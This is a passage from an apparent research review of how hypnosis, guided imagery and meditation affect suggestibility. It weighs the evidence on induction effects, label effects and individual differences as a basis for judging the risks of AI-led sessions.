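# Risks of AI-led hypnosis, guided meditation and other sessions that heighten suggestibility

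## Hypnosis, guided meditation and the meaning of suggestibility

AI systems now write and speak hypnosis and meditation sessions, and some adapt the session to the listener while it runs. Guiding these sessions may give an AI more influence over people than it would have in ordinary conversation. Whether it does depends partly on what psychologists mean by suggestibility, and on whether people who respond strongly to a hypnotist are also easy to mislead or persuade. Researchers have studied both questions for more than sixty years, but in sessions led by a person or played from a tape, so none of the evidence on definitions, scales and theories comes from tests of an AI guide.

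### What the guide says and what the listener does

A suggestion invites a person to experience a change in perception, feeling, thought or movement as if it happened by itself. "Raise your arm" is an instruction, but "your arm is growing light and beginning to float" is a suggestion, because the listener waits for the arm to rise instead of raising it. *A critical review of standardized measures of hypnotic suggestibility* (Acunzo and Terhune, 2021) describes this as the difference between "happenings" and "doings". Researchers use the term "classic suggestion effect" for the feeling that a response was involuntary.

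Researchers have never agreed on what hypnosis is, so Acunzo and Terhune describe only the procedure. It begins with an induction, which aims to turn the person's attention from the surroundings to the guide's words and make them more responsive to the suggestions that follow. The person mostly sits still with their eyes closed and lets things happen.

In guided imagery, a guide describes a scene or sensation and the listener deliberately imagines it, with no need for a hypnotic induction first. The American psychologist Theodore X. Barber thought this "guided imagining" was enough to produce the phenomena attributed to hypnosis, according to *Hypnosis in psychotherapy, psychosomatics and medicine* (Peter, 2024). In one of his introductory texts, Barber told participants that they were taking tests of imagination and would respond more strongly if they tried harder. The scale he built on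 this idea presents the person administering it as a guide or coach and leaves the participant in control, according to *Hypnotic suggestibility scales*, a page on the research website Hypnosis and Suggestion.

In guided meditation, the guide tells the listener to focus on something, such as the breath, a part of the body or a repeated phrase, and to return to it when the mind wanders. In plain guided meditation, the guide doesn't predict what the listener will experience. Immersive virtual reality is more a medium than a kind of session. A headset replaces what the person sees and hears with a computer-generated scene that moves as the head moves, so the person can look around a beach instead of imagining one. A voice in the headset can lead hypnosis, imagery or meditation.

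The labels "hypnosis" and "guided meditation" overlap. A meditation recording that tells listeners their shoulders are growing heavy contains a suggestion, whatever its title. Leo and Wheatcroft (2026), in *State or non-state*, treat hypnosis and meditation as related ways of altering consciousness and expect the result to vary with the exact procedure, its purpose and the cultural meaning people attach to it. A product's name therefore reveals little about its risk, and anyone assessing that risk has to look at the wording.

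### A hypnosis session in order

The most widely used hypnosis test, the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, Form A, is also a complete hypnosis session, so it makes a convenient example. Shor and Orne published it in 1962, and researchers usually play it from a recording. In *Hypnosis measured with monitors of anesthetic depth* (2023), Zech, Seemann and Hansen played the German version to 56 volunteers. The session lasted about 55 minutes, including seven minutes of introduction and nineteen of induction.

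*An Investigation of the Factor Structure of the Harvard Group Scale* (Piesbergen and Peter, 2006) gives a timetable of a slightly shortened hypnosis tape that 144 people heard, each alone in a sealed laboratory room. After a first exercise, in which the head sinks forward, the speaker asks the listener to cooperate and concentrate while staring at a fixed point. From about the twelfth minute, the speaker describes relaxation and heavy eyelids until the listener's eyes close, then finishes the induction by counting. Relaxation is common but not required, and Leo and Wheatcroft mention "active alert" inductions that omit it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the increase in suggestibility from an induction as modest.

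The suggestions themselves take up roughly the next twenty minutes. They range from a hand that sinks under its own weight, which comes first, to an imaginary fly. Two posthypnotic suggestions follow, which should take effect after the session. One is to touch an ankle at a signal, and the other is to forget what happened until a set moment.

In Piesbergen and Peter's study, listeners' average felt depth of hypnosis rose quickly up to the suggestion that their hand was sinking, then fell almost continuously and ended below its starting level. Popular accounts instead describe the subject going ever deeper. Doing tasks seems to wake people up a little, even when a voice is telling them that they are hypnotised.

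The de-induction closes the session by cancelling the suggestions and bringing the person back to ordinary alertness. On the Harvard tape, this return to alertness is done by counting backwards. Clinicians also watch for signs that the client is not fully alert, which a tape cannot do. In the *Howard Alertness Scale* (2026) of the American Society of Clinical Hypnosis (ASCH), the client rates their alertness from 1 to 10 before the induction. After the de-induction, the clinician asks about the experience and observes the client's breathing, posture, eye movement and muscle tone.

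### How a suggestibility scale works

Suggestibility is how strongly a person responds to suggestions. Researchers call it hypnotic suggestibility when they measure it after an induction, and imaginative suggestibility when they give the same suggestions without one. The Harvard scale measures hypnotic suggestibility with twelve items worth one point each.

The items are of three kinds. Some describe a movement that starts by itself: the head falls, the eyes close, a hand sinks or two hands drift together. Five are challenges, in which the voice tells listeners that an arm is too heavy to lift or too stiff to bend, or that they cannot unlock their fingers, shake their head or open their eyes, and then invites them to try. The rest, which involve the fly, the ankle and the forgetting, concern perception and memory. Piesbergen and Peter report that far more people manage the movement items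 than the perceptual and cognitive ones.

Participants score themselves on the Harvard scale, using a booklet after the session, while an examiner scores them on the closely related Stanford scale, Form C. According to *Preliminary study of relationships between hypnotic susceptibility and personality disorder functioning styles*, a participant passes the hand-lowering item if the hand drops at least 15 centimetres within ten seconds, and the arm-immobility item if the arm rises less than 2.5 centimetres in the same time.

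These criteria record only behaviour, which can have several causes. A person's hand may drop because it seemed to sink by itself, because it got tired or because the person wanted to be helpful. A person can also pass a challenge item by not trying very hard. Some versions therefore add questions about involuntariness. The Italian version, quoted in *Intimate relationships and hypnosis*, asks whether the effect seemed to occur entirely on its own and whether the person ever felt they were helping it along. In a sample of 126 paid volunteers, *French Norms for the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, Form A* found that pass rates for some items fell significantly when responses that participants called "entirely voluntary" were counted as failures. So a behavioural score mixes at least two things, going along with the guide and having the suggested experience. They raise different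 worries, because a person can notice and resist social pressure to go along, but the suggested experience feels like something that happens to them rather than something they choose.

Acunzo and Terhune criticise the standard scales more harshly, because they give each suggestion only once and mark it pass or fail, although the same person may respond on one occasion and not on the next. They cite old data on a posthypnotic suggestion to blurt out a particular word on cue, which experimenters tested seven times per person. Sixty-four per cent of participants never responded, 11% responded once, 13% two to four times and 12% five times or more. A single trial would have missed much of this variation. Kallio (2021), in *Time to update our suggestibility scales*, argues for entirely new instruments.

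Total scores are more reliable than scores on single items. Hypnosis and Suggestion's *How is hypnosis measured?* cites high agreement between tests taken ten and twenty-five years apart, and twin studies that point to a genetic component. *The influence of experience and modality of presentation* cites weaker agreement over shorter periods in a Polish sample, where Harvard scores correlated at 0.69 on the same day and 0.58 eight weeks apart. The trait is real, but a single session gives only a rough measure of it.

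The label "highly suggestible" also needs caution, because the share of people it covers varies widely between sources. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science estimates about 10 to 15% of the population. Zech, Riegel and colleagues (2024), in *HGSHS-5:G*, pooled 2,529 test records from 21 studies. In the fifteen studies that used the full Harvard scale, between 16.9% and 47.8% of participants were classed as high, with a cut-off of 8 points out of 11. The participants were mostly young and female, and often students. When a study reports an effect only in "highs", that group may therefore be a tenth of the public or nearly half of a class of volunteers.

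### Two theories and what they imply about risk

According to state theories, an induction produces a distinct condition, popularly called a "trance", which explains why people respond as they do. The American Psychological Association's 2015 definition is close to this view. It describes hypnosis as a state of consciousness with focused attention, reduced awareness of the surroundings and a greater capacity to respond to suggestion. The psychologist John Kihlstrom, in an interview with Cosmic Pancakes, argues that if people really do stop feeling a pain or remembering an event, their consciousness has changed. Peter, a hypnotherapist, adds that brain imaging has ruled out mere play-acting, and he cites neurophysiological evidence that deliberate imagining and responding to a hypnotic suggestion produce different mental representations.

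Social-cognitive theories explain the same responses through ordinary psychological processes. People respond because they expect to (a belief about what a procedure will do is called expectancy), because they want to, and because they imagine what the guide describes. On this view, the induction acts somewhat like a placebo. The classic evidence dates from 1784, when a team led by Benjamin Franklin tested Franz Anton Mesmer's claim to heal with a magnetic fluid and found that the effects depended mainly on patients' belief that they were receiving it. More recent evidence shows that suggestions can work well, and produce corresponding changes in the brain, without an induction.

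State theorists and their opponents disagree less than it seems. Leo and Wheatcroft point out that most state theorists do not insist on a wholly separate mental state, and that their opponents accept that the experiences are genuine. Brain imaging therefore does less to settle the dispute than those who cite it hope, because it shows that something happens in the brain when a person responds, which both sides already believed.

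Zech and colleagues' recordings with anaesthesia monitors are harder to reconcile with a simple state theory. These devices convert brain waves into an index on which values above 95 mean "awake". On one monitor, the average fell from 97.7 to 86.4 during the induction and rose again after the counting backwards. But it fell just as far in people who then responded to few suggestions as in people who responded to many. So even if the drop reflects a trance, the trance does not explain why some people respond to more suggestions than others. The drop may reflect only relaxation, since the index also falls in sleep. The volunteers' ratings of how deeply they had been hypnotised did correlate with their scores (0.74), but they gave those ratings after the session, when anyone who remembered their arm floating had good reason to conclude that they had been deeply hypnotised.

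Each camp's theory suggests where to look for harm, though neither was built to predict it. If hypnosis works through a special state, the danger lies mainly between the induction and the end of the de-induction. The danger should grow with the depth of the state, and the sensible precautions are to control who may induce it, what they may say during it and how they end it. A meditation session that never induced the state would be fairly safe.

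If people respond to hypnosis because of expectancy, motivation and imagination, the risk is not limited to formal hypnosis. It would depend on what the listener believes about the guide, so a company that advertises its voice as unusually powerful may be making it so. A session without any induction could influence a person as much as formal hypnosis, and ending it with a careful backwards count would do little to change an expectation the person arrived with and still holds afterwards. Accurate information about what a session can and cannot do should therefore be protective.

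Leo and Wheatcroft propose, as a compromise, that everyday processes such as absorption and expectation, in the right setting, produce a mild and harmless dissociation (a partial detachment from one's thoughts and surroundings), which may strengthen responses. If they are right, neither set of precautions is enough alone. On balance, the evidence supports treating expectation as a cause of influence in its own right, because suggestion has been shown to work without induction and nobody has found an agreed brain signature of the hypnotic state.

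### Responding, being misled and being persuaded

People often call anyone who is easily led "suggestible", and the older scientific usage was nearly as broad. *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* quotes the psychologist William McDougall's 1919 definition of suggestion as communication that leads someone to accept a proposition with conviction but without logically adequate grounds. That definition would cover a person's arm rising when a hypnotist suggests it is floating, a witness accepting a false detail, and much advertising.

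Later research distinguished hypnotic suggestibility, interrogative suggestibility and persuasion. A hypnosis scale measures how a person responds to a guide's open suggestions about the person's own experience. Interrogative suggestibility is the tendency to accept misleading information under questioning. The standard test is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, and *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls* explains its two main measures. "Yield" counts how often a person accepts a leading question, and "shift" counts how often the person changes an answer after being told, in effect, to do better. Persuasion is broader than either kind of suggestibility and includes open argument, where the listener can examine the reasons.

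In *Revisiting the domain of suggestion*, Stein, Faerman and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the first two correlate, using 55 correlations between pairs of suggestibility scales from 18 studies. Their "direct" scales use open suggestions about experience, with or without an induction. The last column, added here, squares each correlation to give the share of variation that the two measures have in common.

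| Scales compared | Number of correlations | Pooled correlation | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct with direct | 37 | 0.62 | 38% |
| Interrogative with interrogative | 4 | 0.86 | 74% |
| Direct with interrogative | 9 | 0.07 | 0.5% |

A person's score on a hypnosis scale is thus almost useless for predicting whether they will accept a leading question. This conclusion rests on only nine correlations, but they agreed closely, and clinical findings that Stein and colleagues cite also support it. Patients with dissociative disorders respond more than average to direct suggestions but only to a typical degree to misleading questions, while patients with psychosis show the reverse pattern.

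Agreeing with an interviewer's false detail is different from coming to remember it. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* (2026) found that people who generally comply with others gave in more to leading questions on the spot, but compliance did not predict suggestibility at a delayed test. Researchers disagree about whether the Gudjonsson scale predicts false memories. Stein and colleagues call interrogative suggestibility a reliable predictor of them, while *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* (2026) found that it did not predict who would misremember an event after receiving misinformation about it.

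The table has no figure for persuasion by argument because Stein and colleagues included only scales that administer suggestions, and none of those measures whether a person changes their mind when given reasons. It is therefore a guess that someone who responds strongly to hypnosis will be easy to persuade in a political or commercial discussion.

These correlations compare people with one another, so they do not measure how a session changes a listener. They show that people who respond most to a hypnotist are not especially likely to accept a false detail. But an hour with a calm and trusted voice could make every listener somewhat readier to accept misinformation, and the correlation between the two traits would still be close to zero. To test for such an effect, researchers have to give the same misleading information or the same argument to people with and without the session and compare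 their responses.

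## How much a hypnotic induction raises suggestibility

If an induction makes people respond more strongly to what the guide says next, it adds to the risk of an AI-led session. Psychologists have measured this extra response since the 1930s by giving people the same suggestions with and without an induction and comparing the scores. The evidence comes from sessions led by a hypnotist or a recording, so it applies to AI guides only to the extent that listeners respond to them in the same way.

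### The size of the gain

Kirsch and Braffman (2001), in *Imaginative Suggestibility and Hypnotizability*, argue that people respond to suggestions almost as much without an induction as after one. They draw on six studies, which all found a gain of 1 to 2 points on a 12-point scale, according to Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Modification of suggestibility*. Martin and Dienes, in *Bayes to the rescue*, pooled four experiments and estimated a gain of 1.46 suggestions out of 10, with a standard error of 0.20, which would be about 1.75 points on a 12-point scale.

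John Kihlstrom disagrees that this gain is small. In his interview with Cosmic Pancakes, he converts the older results into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Clark Hull's four studies, published in 1933, timed people's responses to a simple suggestion of movement, such as swaying. An induction cut the time by 38%, which Kihlstrom converts to a *d* of 0.80. He gives the same figure for a 1961 experiment by Weitzenhoffer and Sjoberg, who used seventeen suggestions of many kinds. For Hilgard and Tart's 1966 comparison of hypnosis with instructions to imagine, he gives 0.64 when the same people are compared under both conditions and 0.42 when separate groups are compared.

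Comparing these figures with Kirsch and Braffman's requires the standard deviation of the scores. *Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?* (Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 5.61 points on the Harvard scale, with a standard deviation of 2.38, for 38 people, most of them students. A gain of 1 point is then 1 ÷ 2.38, or 0.42 standard deviations, and a gain of 2 points is 0.84. Kihlstrom's range is 0.42 to 0.80. The two sides are therefore describing an effect of nearly the same size, though one calls it small and the other calls it large.

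The match is a little less close than it looks. When each person takes both tests, researchers often calculate *d* from the standard deviation of the changes, which is smaller than that of the scores if people keep roughly the same rank. If scores are equally spread on both tests, the standard deviation of the changes is that of the scores multiplied by √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between the tests. Weitzenhoffer and Sjoberg found a correlation of 0.79, which gives a multiplier of 0.65. If Kihlstrom calculated *d* for their study this way, as he did for Hull's data, his 0.80 equals about 0.52 standard deviations of the scores, or 1.2 points on the Harvard scale, which is still within Kirsch and Braffman's range.

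The disagreement is over what to compare the gain with. Kirsch and Braffman compare it with the response people give without an induction. If the average score after an induction is 5.6 points and the induction supplied 1 or 2 of them, between 64% and 82% of the response would have occurred anyway. Kihlstrom compares the gain with the differences between people, and by that standard most psychologists would be delighted with it. He also points out that a high correlation between the two tests doesn't rule out a real effect. If everyone gained exactly two points, the correlation would be perfect even though the induction had raised every score.

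Kirsch and Braffman's comparison is the more useful one for assessing an AI-led session. Cutting the induction would reduce the average listener's response by roughly a fifth to a third.

Kirsch and Braffman argue that a trance isn't needed to explain who scores high. A person's suggestibility without an induction, expectancy, motivation and reaction time together account for as much of the variation in hypnotic suggestibility as the scale's reliability allows. This result concerns differences between people and doesn't by itself explain why the average score rises after an induction, though expectancy and motivation are the obvious candidates.

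An induction doesn't raise every listener's score by the average of a point and a half. Terhune and Cardeña (2016), in *Nuances and Uncertainties regarding Hypnotic Inductions*, report that in Braffman and Kirsch's 1999 data an induction raised suggestibility in about 45% of people and lowered it in about 28%. Some of that variation is probably noise, because people who take an imperfect test twice are likely to get different scores. It would therefore be rash to conclude that an induction makes more than a quarter of people less suggestible.

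### Order effects and unsuitable controls

In many of these experiments the same people take one test with an induction and one without, and the order can inflate or hide the gain. If the test without an induction comes first, people may score higher on the second test because they have had practice, and those who know that hypnosis is coming may hold back on the first. Both effects would make the induction look more powerful than it is, while boredom or tiredness would make it look weaker. If the induction comes first, people who have just felt an arm float may expect it to float again and so score higher on the second test than they otherwise would, which would hide part of the gain.

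Hypnosis and Suggestion describes an experiment by Wickless and Kirsch which shows that this kind of carry-over can happen. The experimenters suggested changes in colour and sound while secretly altering the lighting and sound in the room, so participants seemed to be responding very well. These participants then scored higher on a suggestibility scale, and the increase remained after the experimenters had explained the trick. Telling people they had above-average hypnotic ability, based on a bogus questionnaire, made no difference.

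Researchers usually control for test order by giving half the participants one sequence and half the other, and Martin and Dienes averaged over both where they could. This cancels a simple practice effect, but not carry-over that is stronger in one direction than in the other. Stein and colleagues also found higher correlations between suggestibility scales when participants took both on one day, so Weitzenhoffer and Sjoberg's correlation of 0.79 may somewhat overstate how consistent people are.

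Separate groups avoid the problem but need more people. Kirsch, Mazzoni and colleagues (2008), in *Slipping into trance*, randomly assigned 136 American students to two groups. One group heard an induction, while the other was told that the experiment had nothing to do with hypnosis and that they should stay alert and pull themselves out of anything that felt like a hypnotic state. They used this unusual control to answer sceptics who say that very suggestible people drift into hypnosis as soon as they hear a suggestion, which would make an ordinary no-induction condition a poor comparison.

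On average, the hypnosis group passed 1.73 of seven suggestions by the behavioural criteria and the other group passed 1.20, a *d* of 0.38. The groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they felt the suggested effects (*d* = 0.16) or in how involuntary their responses seemed (*d* = 0.20). However, samples of this size could have missed a true difference of nearly half a standard deviation in felt response, so the experiment is better evidence against a large effect than for no effect. The results also make the "slipping" explanation hard to defend, because the other group reported much less trance but responded almost as well.

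The two comparisons between separate groups gave 0.38 here and 0.42 in Hilgard and Tart's data, both at the bottom of Kihlstrom's range. This is a modest reason to think the true gain is closer to one point than two.

Standard scales may also miss suggestions for which an induction matters more. Terhune and Cardeña cite an experiment in which a suggestion that people would fail to recognise themselves in a mirror worked eight times as often after an induction as without one. In another study, of suggested delusions, people responded about as often without an induction but more slowly. But a suggestion that printed words were meaningless disrupted reading about equally well with or without hypnosis. Terhune and Cardeña suspect that an induction helps more with difficult suggestions about perception and belief than with simple movements, such as a hand sinking or an arm stiffening. If they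 are right, an average over a scale made up largely of simple movements gives little information about how much an induction strengthens the suggestions that would most worry a safety assessor.

Kekecs and colleagues raise a fair objection to experiments like the mirror one. These experiments compare hypnosis with a condition that is not labelled hypnosis, so they cannot separate the effect of the induction from the effect of people knowing they are being hypnotised.

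### Which parts of an induction do the work

Terhune and Cardeña divide the usual research induction into four parts. The guide identifies the procedure as hypnosis, encourages a receptive attitude, suggests relaxation and directs the listener's attention to the guide's words and the experiences they describe.

Inductions don't need to include relaxation, since those that use physical exercise or suggestions of alertness work as well. Encouraging absorption appears to raise suggestibility. In one experiment, encouraging people to think less critically also raised it, while additional relaxation suggestions had less effect than either. Calling the procedure hypnosis also raises suggestibility. Length seems to matter little. One study found a noticeable advantage for a ten-minute induction over a one-minute one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

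Hypnotherapists often believe that some styles of induction are much more powerful than others. For *Bayes to the rescue*, Martin and Dienes asked at most fifteen hypnotherapists to predict the results of different styles, then compared the predictions with published experiments. The therapists expected an indirect, permissive style to raise the score from a standard induction by 0.73 of a suggestion out of ten. The experiment found a difference of about 0.01, and its data were four to five times more probable if the two styles were equally effective than if they differed by the amounts Martin and Dienes considered plausible. They call for more research on most other styles. Their findings therefore weakly support the view that it doesn't matter which induction is used, and they don't justify marketing one as especially powerful.

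A slow voice and talk of heavy limbs make a recording sound hypnotic but may add little to its influence. An invitation to stop analysing and let the words in deserves more attention when judging a script, even if the session is brisk and never mentions sleep. However, the evidence on each part of an induction is thin, and researchers have mostly tested the parts one at a time. *Cognitive simulation along with neural adaptation explain effects of suggestions* leaves inductions out of its theory on the grounds that their contribution is too poorly established.

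### The effect of the word "hypnosis"

*Does 'hypnosis' by any other name smell as sweet?* (Gandhi and Oakley, 2005) is the best-known test of whether calling an induction "hypnosis" affects how much it raises suggestibility. The experimenters gave people eight standard suggestions before and after an induction. They told half the participants that it was hypnosis, and for the other half they replaced every mention of hypnosis with "relaxation". Suggestibility rose modestly after the procedure called "relaxation" and much more after the same procedure called "hypnosis". Everyone took the tests in the same order, so practice can't explain the difference between the groups.

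Older experiments had similar results. Kekecs and colleagues describe one in which Lynn and co-workers presented a set of suggestions as hypnosis to everyone but gave only some people an induction, and found no difference in response. In another, Baker and Kirsch gave people a placebo pill described as a hypnotic drug that increases suggestibility. Suggestions of pain relief then worked as well as they did after a standard induction. In one partial exception, fake brain-wave feedback produced slightly lower scores on the Stanford scale than real inductions did, though people's own ratings of their responses were similar.

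Kihlstrom tells a story about George Estabrooks, who began recording his inductions in the 1920s. Estabrooks put on a record for a volunteer, left the room and came back to find the man deeply hypnotised. He later discovered that he had played a Swiss yodeller instead of the induction. Kihlstrom heard the story from the psychologist Martin Orne, who loved telling it, so it may have been embellished. Kihlstrom thinks the volunteer was already very hypnotisable and had arrived prepared for hypnosis.

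The effect of the word "hypnosis" depends on what the listener believes will happen, and a different word could create the same belief. Terhune and Cardeña expect the word to have little effect, or even to reduce responses, in cultures where it doesn't carry the associations it has in the West.

### Real and sham inductions under true and false names

Kekecs and colleagues separated the effect of the name "hypnosis" from the effect of the procedure more thoroughly than earlier researchers had. They independently varied what people received and what they were told they were receiving, as some drug trials do with medicines and placebos. They recruited 52 participants, not counting nine they had discarded because of a programming error. They then excluded one for a software fault and five who had attended a lecture on hypnosis. That left 46, about three-quarters of them women and most aged 18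 to 24.

Each participant completed four trials alone with a computer, with a different recording in each. Two recordings were conventional inductions, one based on relaxation and one on confusion. The other two were shams: white noise and a recording the researchers called "embedded" hypnosis. The software randomly chose one real and one sham induction to present as highly effective hypnosis. It presented the other two as control procedures that might be relaxing but could not hypnotise anyone. Before each recording, participants rated from 0 to 10 how deeply hypnotised they expected to become. They listened for six minutes, sat in silence for five, heard a de-induction and then rated how deeply hypnotised they had become. The table gives their average depth ratings.

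| Recording | Presented as a control | Presented as hypnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation (real induction) | 2.78 | 6.00 |
| Confusion (real induction) | 3.89 | 5.63 |
| White noise (sham) | 3.41 | 5.41 |
| "Embedded" (sham) | 1.34 | 3.59 |

Participants reported almost twice the hypnotic depth after white noise labelled as hypnosis as after a genuine relaxation induction labelled as a control. On average, calling a recording hypnosis raised reported depth by about 2.6 points. In a statistical model that adjusted for each person's expectations, the label added 1.73 points (95% credible interval 0.84 to 2.63). The adjusted figure understates the label's full effect, because the label worked partly by raising those expectations, by 3.41 points.

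Real inductions also added 1.08 points (0.40 to 1.75) after the same adjustment, which a pure expectancy theory does not predict. Almost all of this difference arose because the "embedded" recording did poorly; white noise did about as well as the real inductions. But state theorists would also have to explain how white noise, which has no hypnotic content, induces the special state. Kekecs and colleagues suggest that white noise may help people focus, or that listeners' expectations changed while the "embedded" recording was playing. They measured expectations only beforehand, so they could not check for such a change.

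By the end, about 65% of participants said they had suspected some trick. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the 100 trials (54% of the total) in which the deception appeared to have worked. In the full sample, the data had been about eleven times more probable if the procedure made a difference than if it did not. In the 100 trials, real inductions no longer had an advantage, and the data were 6.4 times more probable if the procedure made no difference than if it did.

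Leaving out suspicious participants could bias the smaller analysis. Some may have become suspicious because a sham did nothing for them, and removing their trials would remove evidence that shams work less well. Kekecs and colleagues base their conclusions on the full sample. The label had an effect in both analyses, but whether the procedure has one remains in doubt.

They also recorded brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) during the silent periods and examined nine measures that earlier studies had linked to hypnosis. None gave clear evidence of a difference between real and sham inductions or between the two labels. Combining all nine did not reliably show which type of induction a person had heard. Fast brain activity called gamma fell at the back of the head after two of the four inductions when participants believed they were hypnosis. However, one of those two was the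 "embedded" sham, and deeper relaxation would explain the drop just as well as a hypnotic state would.

Another kind of activity, alpha, was lower in all the trials than during the initial rest, whatever people heard and whatever they thought it was. This was most likely because they had been sitting with their eyes closed for longer. Researchers who compared hypnosis with a short rest beforehand in earlier studies may have mistaken this drop for a sign of trance. A product marketed as detecting hypnosis from a user's brain waves would have to avoid the same mistake.

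Kekecs and colleagues measured depth by asking people how hypnotised they felt, but did not then test suggestibility, which is how many suggestions they would respond to. The two can diverge widely. In *Slipping into trance*, the groups differed by 0.83 standard deviations in how hypnotised they felt and by less than half that in their responses. In an earlier experiment by Kekecs's group, white noise and a conventional induction made suggestions of pain relief equally effective, although people who heard the noise reported feeling slightly less hypnotised. So the 2.6 points show how strongly a label can shape what people think is happening to them. Gandhi and Oakley's experiment is better evidence that a label also changes how they respond.

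### Differences between people

An induction raises the average score by a point or two, but people differ by much more than that. In the Harvard scores that Kekecs and colleagues collected, someone one standard deviation above the average would pass nearly five more suggestions than someone one standard deviation below it. The more suggestible person would probably still respond more without an induction than the less suggestible person would with one.

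*Hypnosis as a Mechanism of Emotion Regulation and Self-Integration* also estimates that 10 to 15% of people are highly suggestible, a similar share respond very little, and most fall in between. Suggestibility scores seem to rise modestly during childhood and adolescence and decline gradually in old age. *Hypnosis and Suggestion* describes a 75-minute training programme that raises motivation and teaches people how to respond. Afterwards, at least half of those who had scored low commonly score high. Critics say the trainees have merely learned to comply. Defenders reply that the trainees' reported experiences are indistinguishable from those of naturally suggestible people, and that the change lasts for at least four months.

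Drugs can also raise suggestibility scores. In one experiment that Hypnosis and Suggestion lists, cannabis increased Harvard scores by 22.6%, compared with about 0.5% in the control condition. Unlike a laboratory, an app used at home can't turn away someone who has been smoking cannabis.

If a product has a million users who resemble the general population, 100,000 to 150,000 of them are highly suggestible. The number could be higher for a hypnosis app, because people who respond well to hypnosis may be more likely to download one. Highly suggestible users are the most likely to experience a suggestion as something happening to them. Scores on suggestibility scales barely predict whether a person will accept misleading information, so these users are not necessarily gullible.

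Such numbers make rare problems easy to miss in testing. Suppose, for illustration, that a badly worded suggestion harmed one in every hundred highly suggestible users and nobody else. It would harm 1,000 to 1,500 of the million users, but a trial with 100 ordinary users would have only about a one-in-ten to one-in-seven chance of including anyone it would harm.

An induction may raise suggestibility more in people with dissociative, post-traumatic and functional neurological disorders than in most people. Terhune and Cardeña note that people with these disorders tend to score high on hypnotic suggestibility, while their suggestibility without an induction seems to be normal. Terhune and Cardeña call this evidence preliminary and indirect, but it matters here because people with these disorders may well turn to an app for help.

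### What a score predicts, and what a name conceals

Giving each new user a short suggestibility test would be of little use for predicting how that person will respond, though scores are informative about groups. They predict how well hypnosis works as a treatment, but weakly. *Hypnotic suggestibility as a moderator of treatment response* (Siewert, Brinkhaus and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.24, so suggestibility accounts for about 6% of the variation in results. If half of all patients improved, a correlation of that size would mean that about 62% of the more suggestible half did, against 38% of the less suggestible half. Pain relief may be an exception, since highly suggestible people typically get substantially more of it from hypnosis than people who score low.

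Siewert and colleagues looked for the same relationship in 94 people with depressive symptoms, assigned to group hypnosis, muscle relaxation or a waiting list. They found no sign of it, but the trial was too small to settle the question. Only 24 people in the hypnosis group had complete data, fewer than the 134 needed, so the trial had a 21% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24.

These figures all concern benefit and don't show whether suggestibility predicts harm any better. It would be unwise to let a company screen out the top tenth of scorers and declare the remaining users safe, because people in the middle of the range still respond to several suggestions out of twelve.

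Dropping the word "hypnosis" would not be enough either. Judging by Gandhi and Oakley's results, a company would probably weaken the effect of its hypnosis track by renaming it "deep relaxation", which would make the track safer if the effect is unwanted. But their "relaxation" group also became somewhat more suggestible, and people show most of their response to a suggestion without any induction. A highly suggestible person who plays a bedtime story in which the listener's arms grow too heavy to lift may find that they can't lift their own arms.

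## Suggestibility in meditation, guided imagery and virtual reality

A session with no formal hypnotic induction might still make listeners more suggestible, or it might attract people who were already suggestible. A company can rewrite a script that raises suggestibility, but if its product attracts suggestible people, it has to make the product safe for them whatever script it uses. Researchers have studied these questions with human guides, recordings and headset software that follows a fixed script, so their findings apply to AI guides only by analogy.

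### Experienced meditators respond less to hypnosis

The psychologist Rebecca Semmens-Wheeler compared twelve expert meditators with more than 500 people in a University of Sussex database, as Dienes, Lush and colleagues describe in *Hypnosis as self-deception; Meditation as self-insight*. The meditators responded to an average of three out of twelve hypnotic suggestions, and the others responded to 5.5. The two groups had similar attitudes to hypnosis and expected to respond about equally well, and the gap remained after Semmens-Wheeler adjusted for both. So long-term meditators don't seem to be unusually suggestible.

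Her colleagues still worried that a short questionnaire might miss some religious reservation about hypnosis. So a student, Andreea Avram, recruited 14 people who had practised mindfulness for at least five years and 14 non-meditators matched for age and gender. Half of each group had an ordinary hypnosis session. The other half received the same suggestions, presented as exercises in keeping with Buddhist beliefs. They were first told that imagination can produce experiences and that no self exists to author actions. Everyone rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they expected to feel each effect, and later how strongly they had felt it.

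| Group | Version | Expected | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditators | Hypnosis | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Meditators | Buddhist exercises | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Non-meditators | Hypnosis | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Non-meditators | Buddhist exercises | 1.5 | 2.0 |

These meditators, unlike Semmens-Wheeler's, expected very little, which could explain much of their weak response. It may not explain all of it, because they felt even less than they had predicted, while the non-meditators felt slightly more. Each row of the table represents seven people, too few to show how much of the difference was due to expectancy.

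The link between mindfulness and suggestibility is weaker in people who aren't expert meditators. In Semmens-Wheeler's research, highly suggestible people rated their everyday mindfulness at 3.28 on a six-point scale, and people low in suggestibility rated theirs at 3.52. Black and Green found a correlation of −0.29 between suggestibility scores on the Harvard scale and a measure of attention to the breath, but almost none (0.03) between those scores and a broader mindfulness questionnaire. The low suggestibility scores of a dozen experts are therefore a poor basis for predicting how suggestible someone who meditates with an app for ten minutes a day will be.

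### Why meditation might lower suggestibility or raise it

Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, explain the experts' low scores with the "cold control" theory of hypnosis. According to this theory, a person who hears that their arm is floating upwards lifts it intentionally, and the response is hypnotic because they wrongly believe they have no such intention. Mindfulness trains people to notice their intentions, because a meditator can only keep attention on the breath by noticing each intention to attend to something else. Someone who is good at this should also notice the intention to lift the arm, which would spoil the feeling that it rose by itself.

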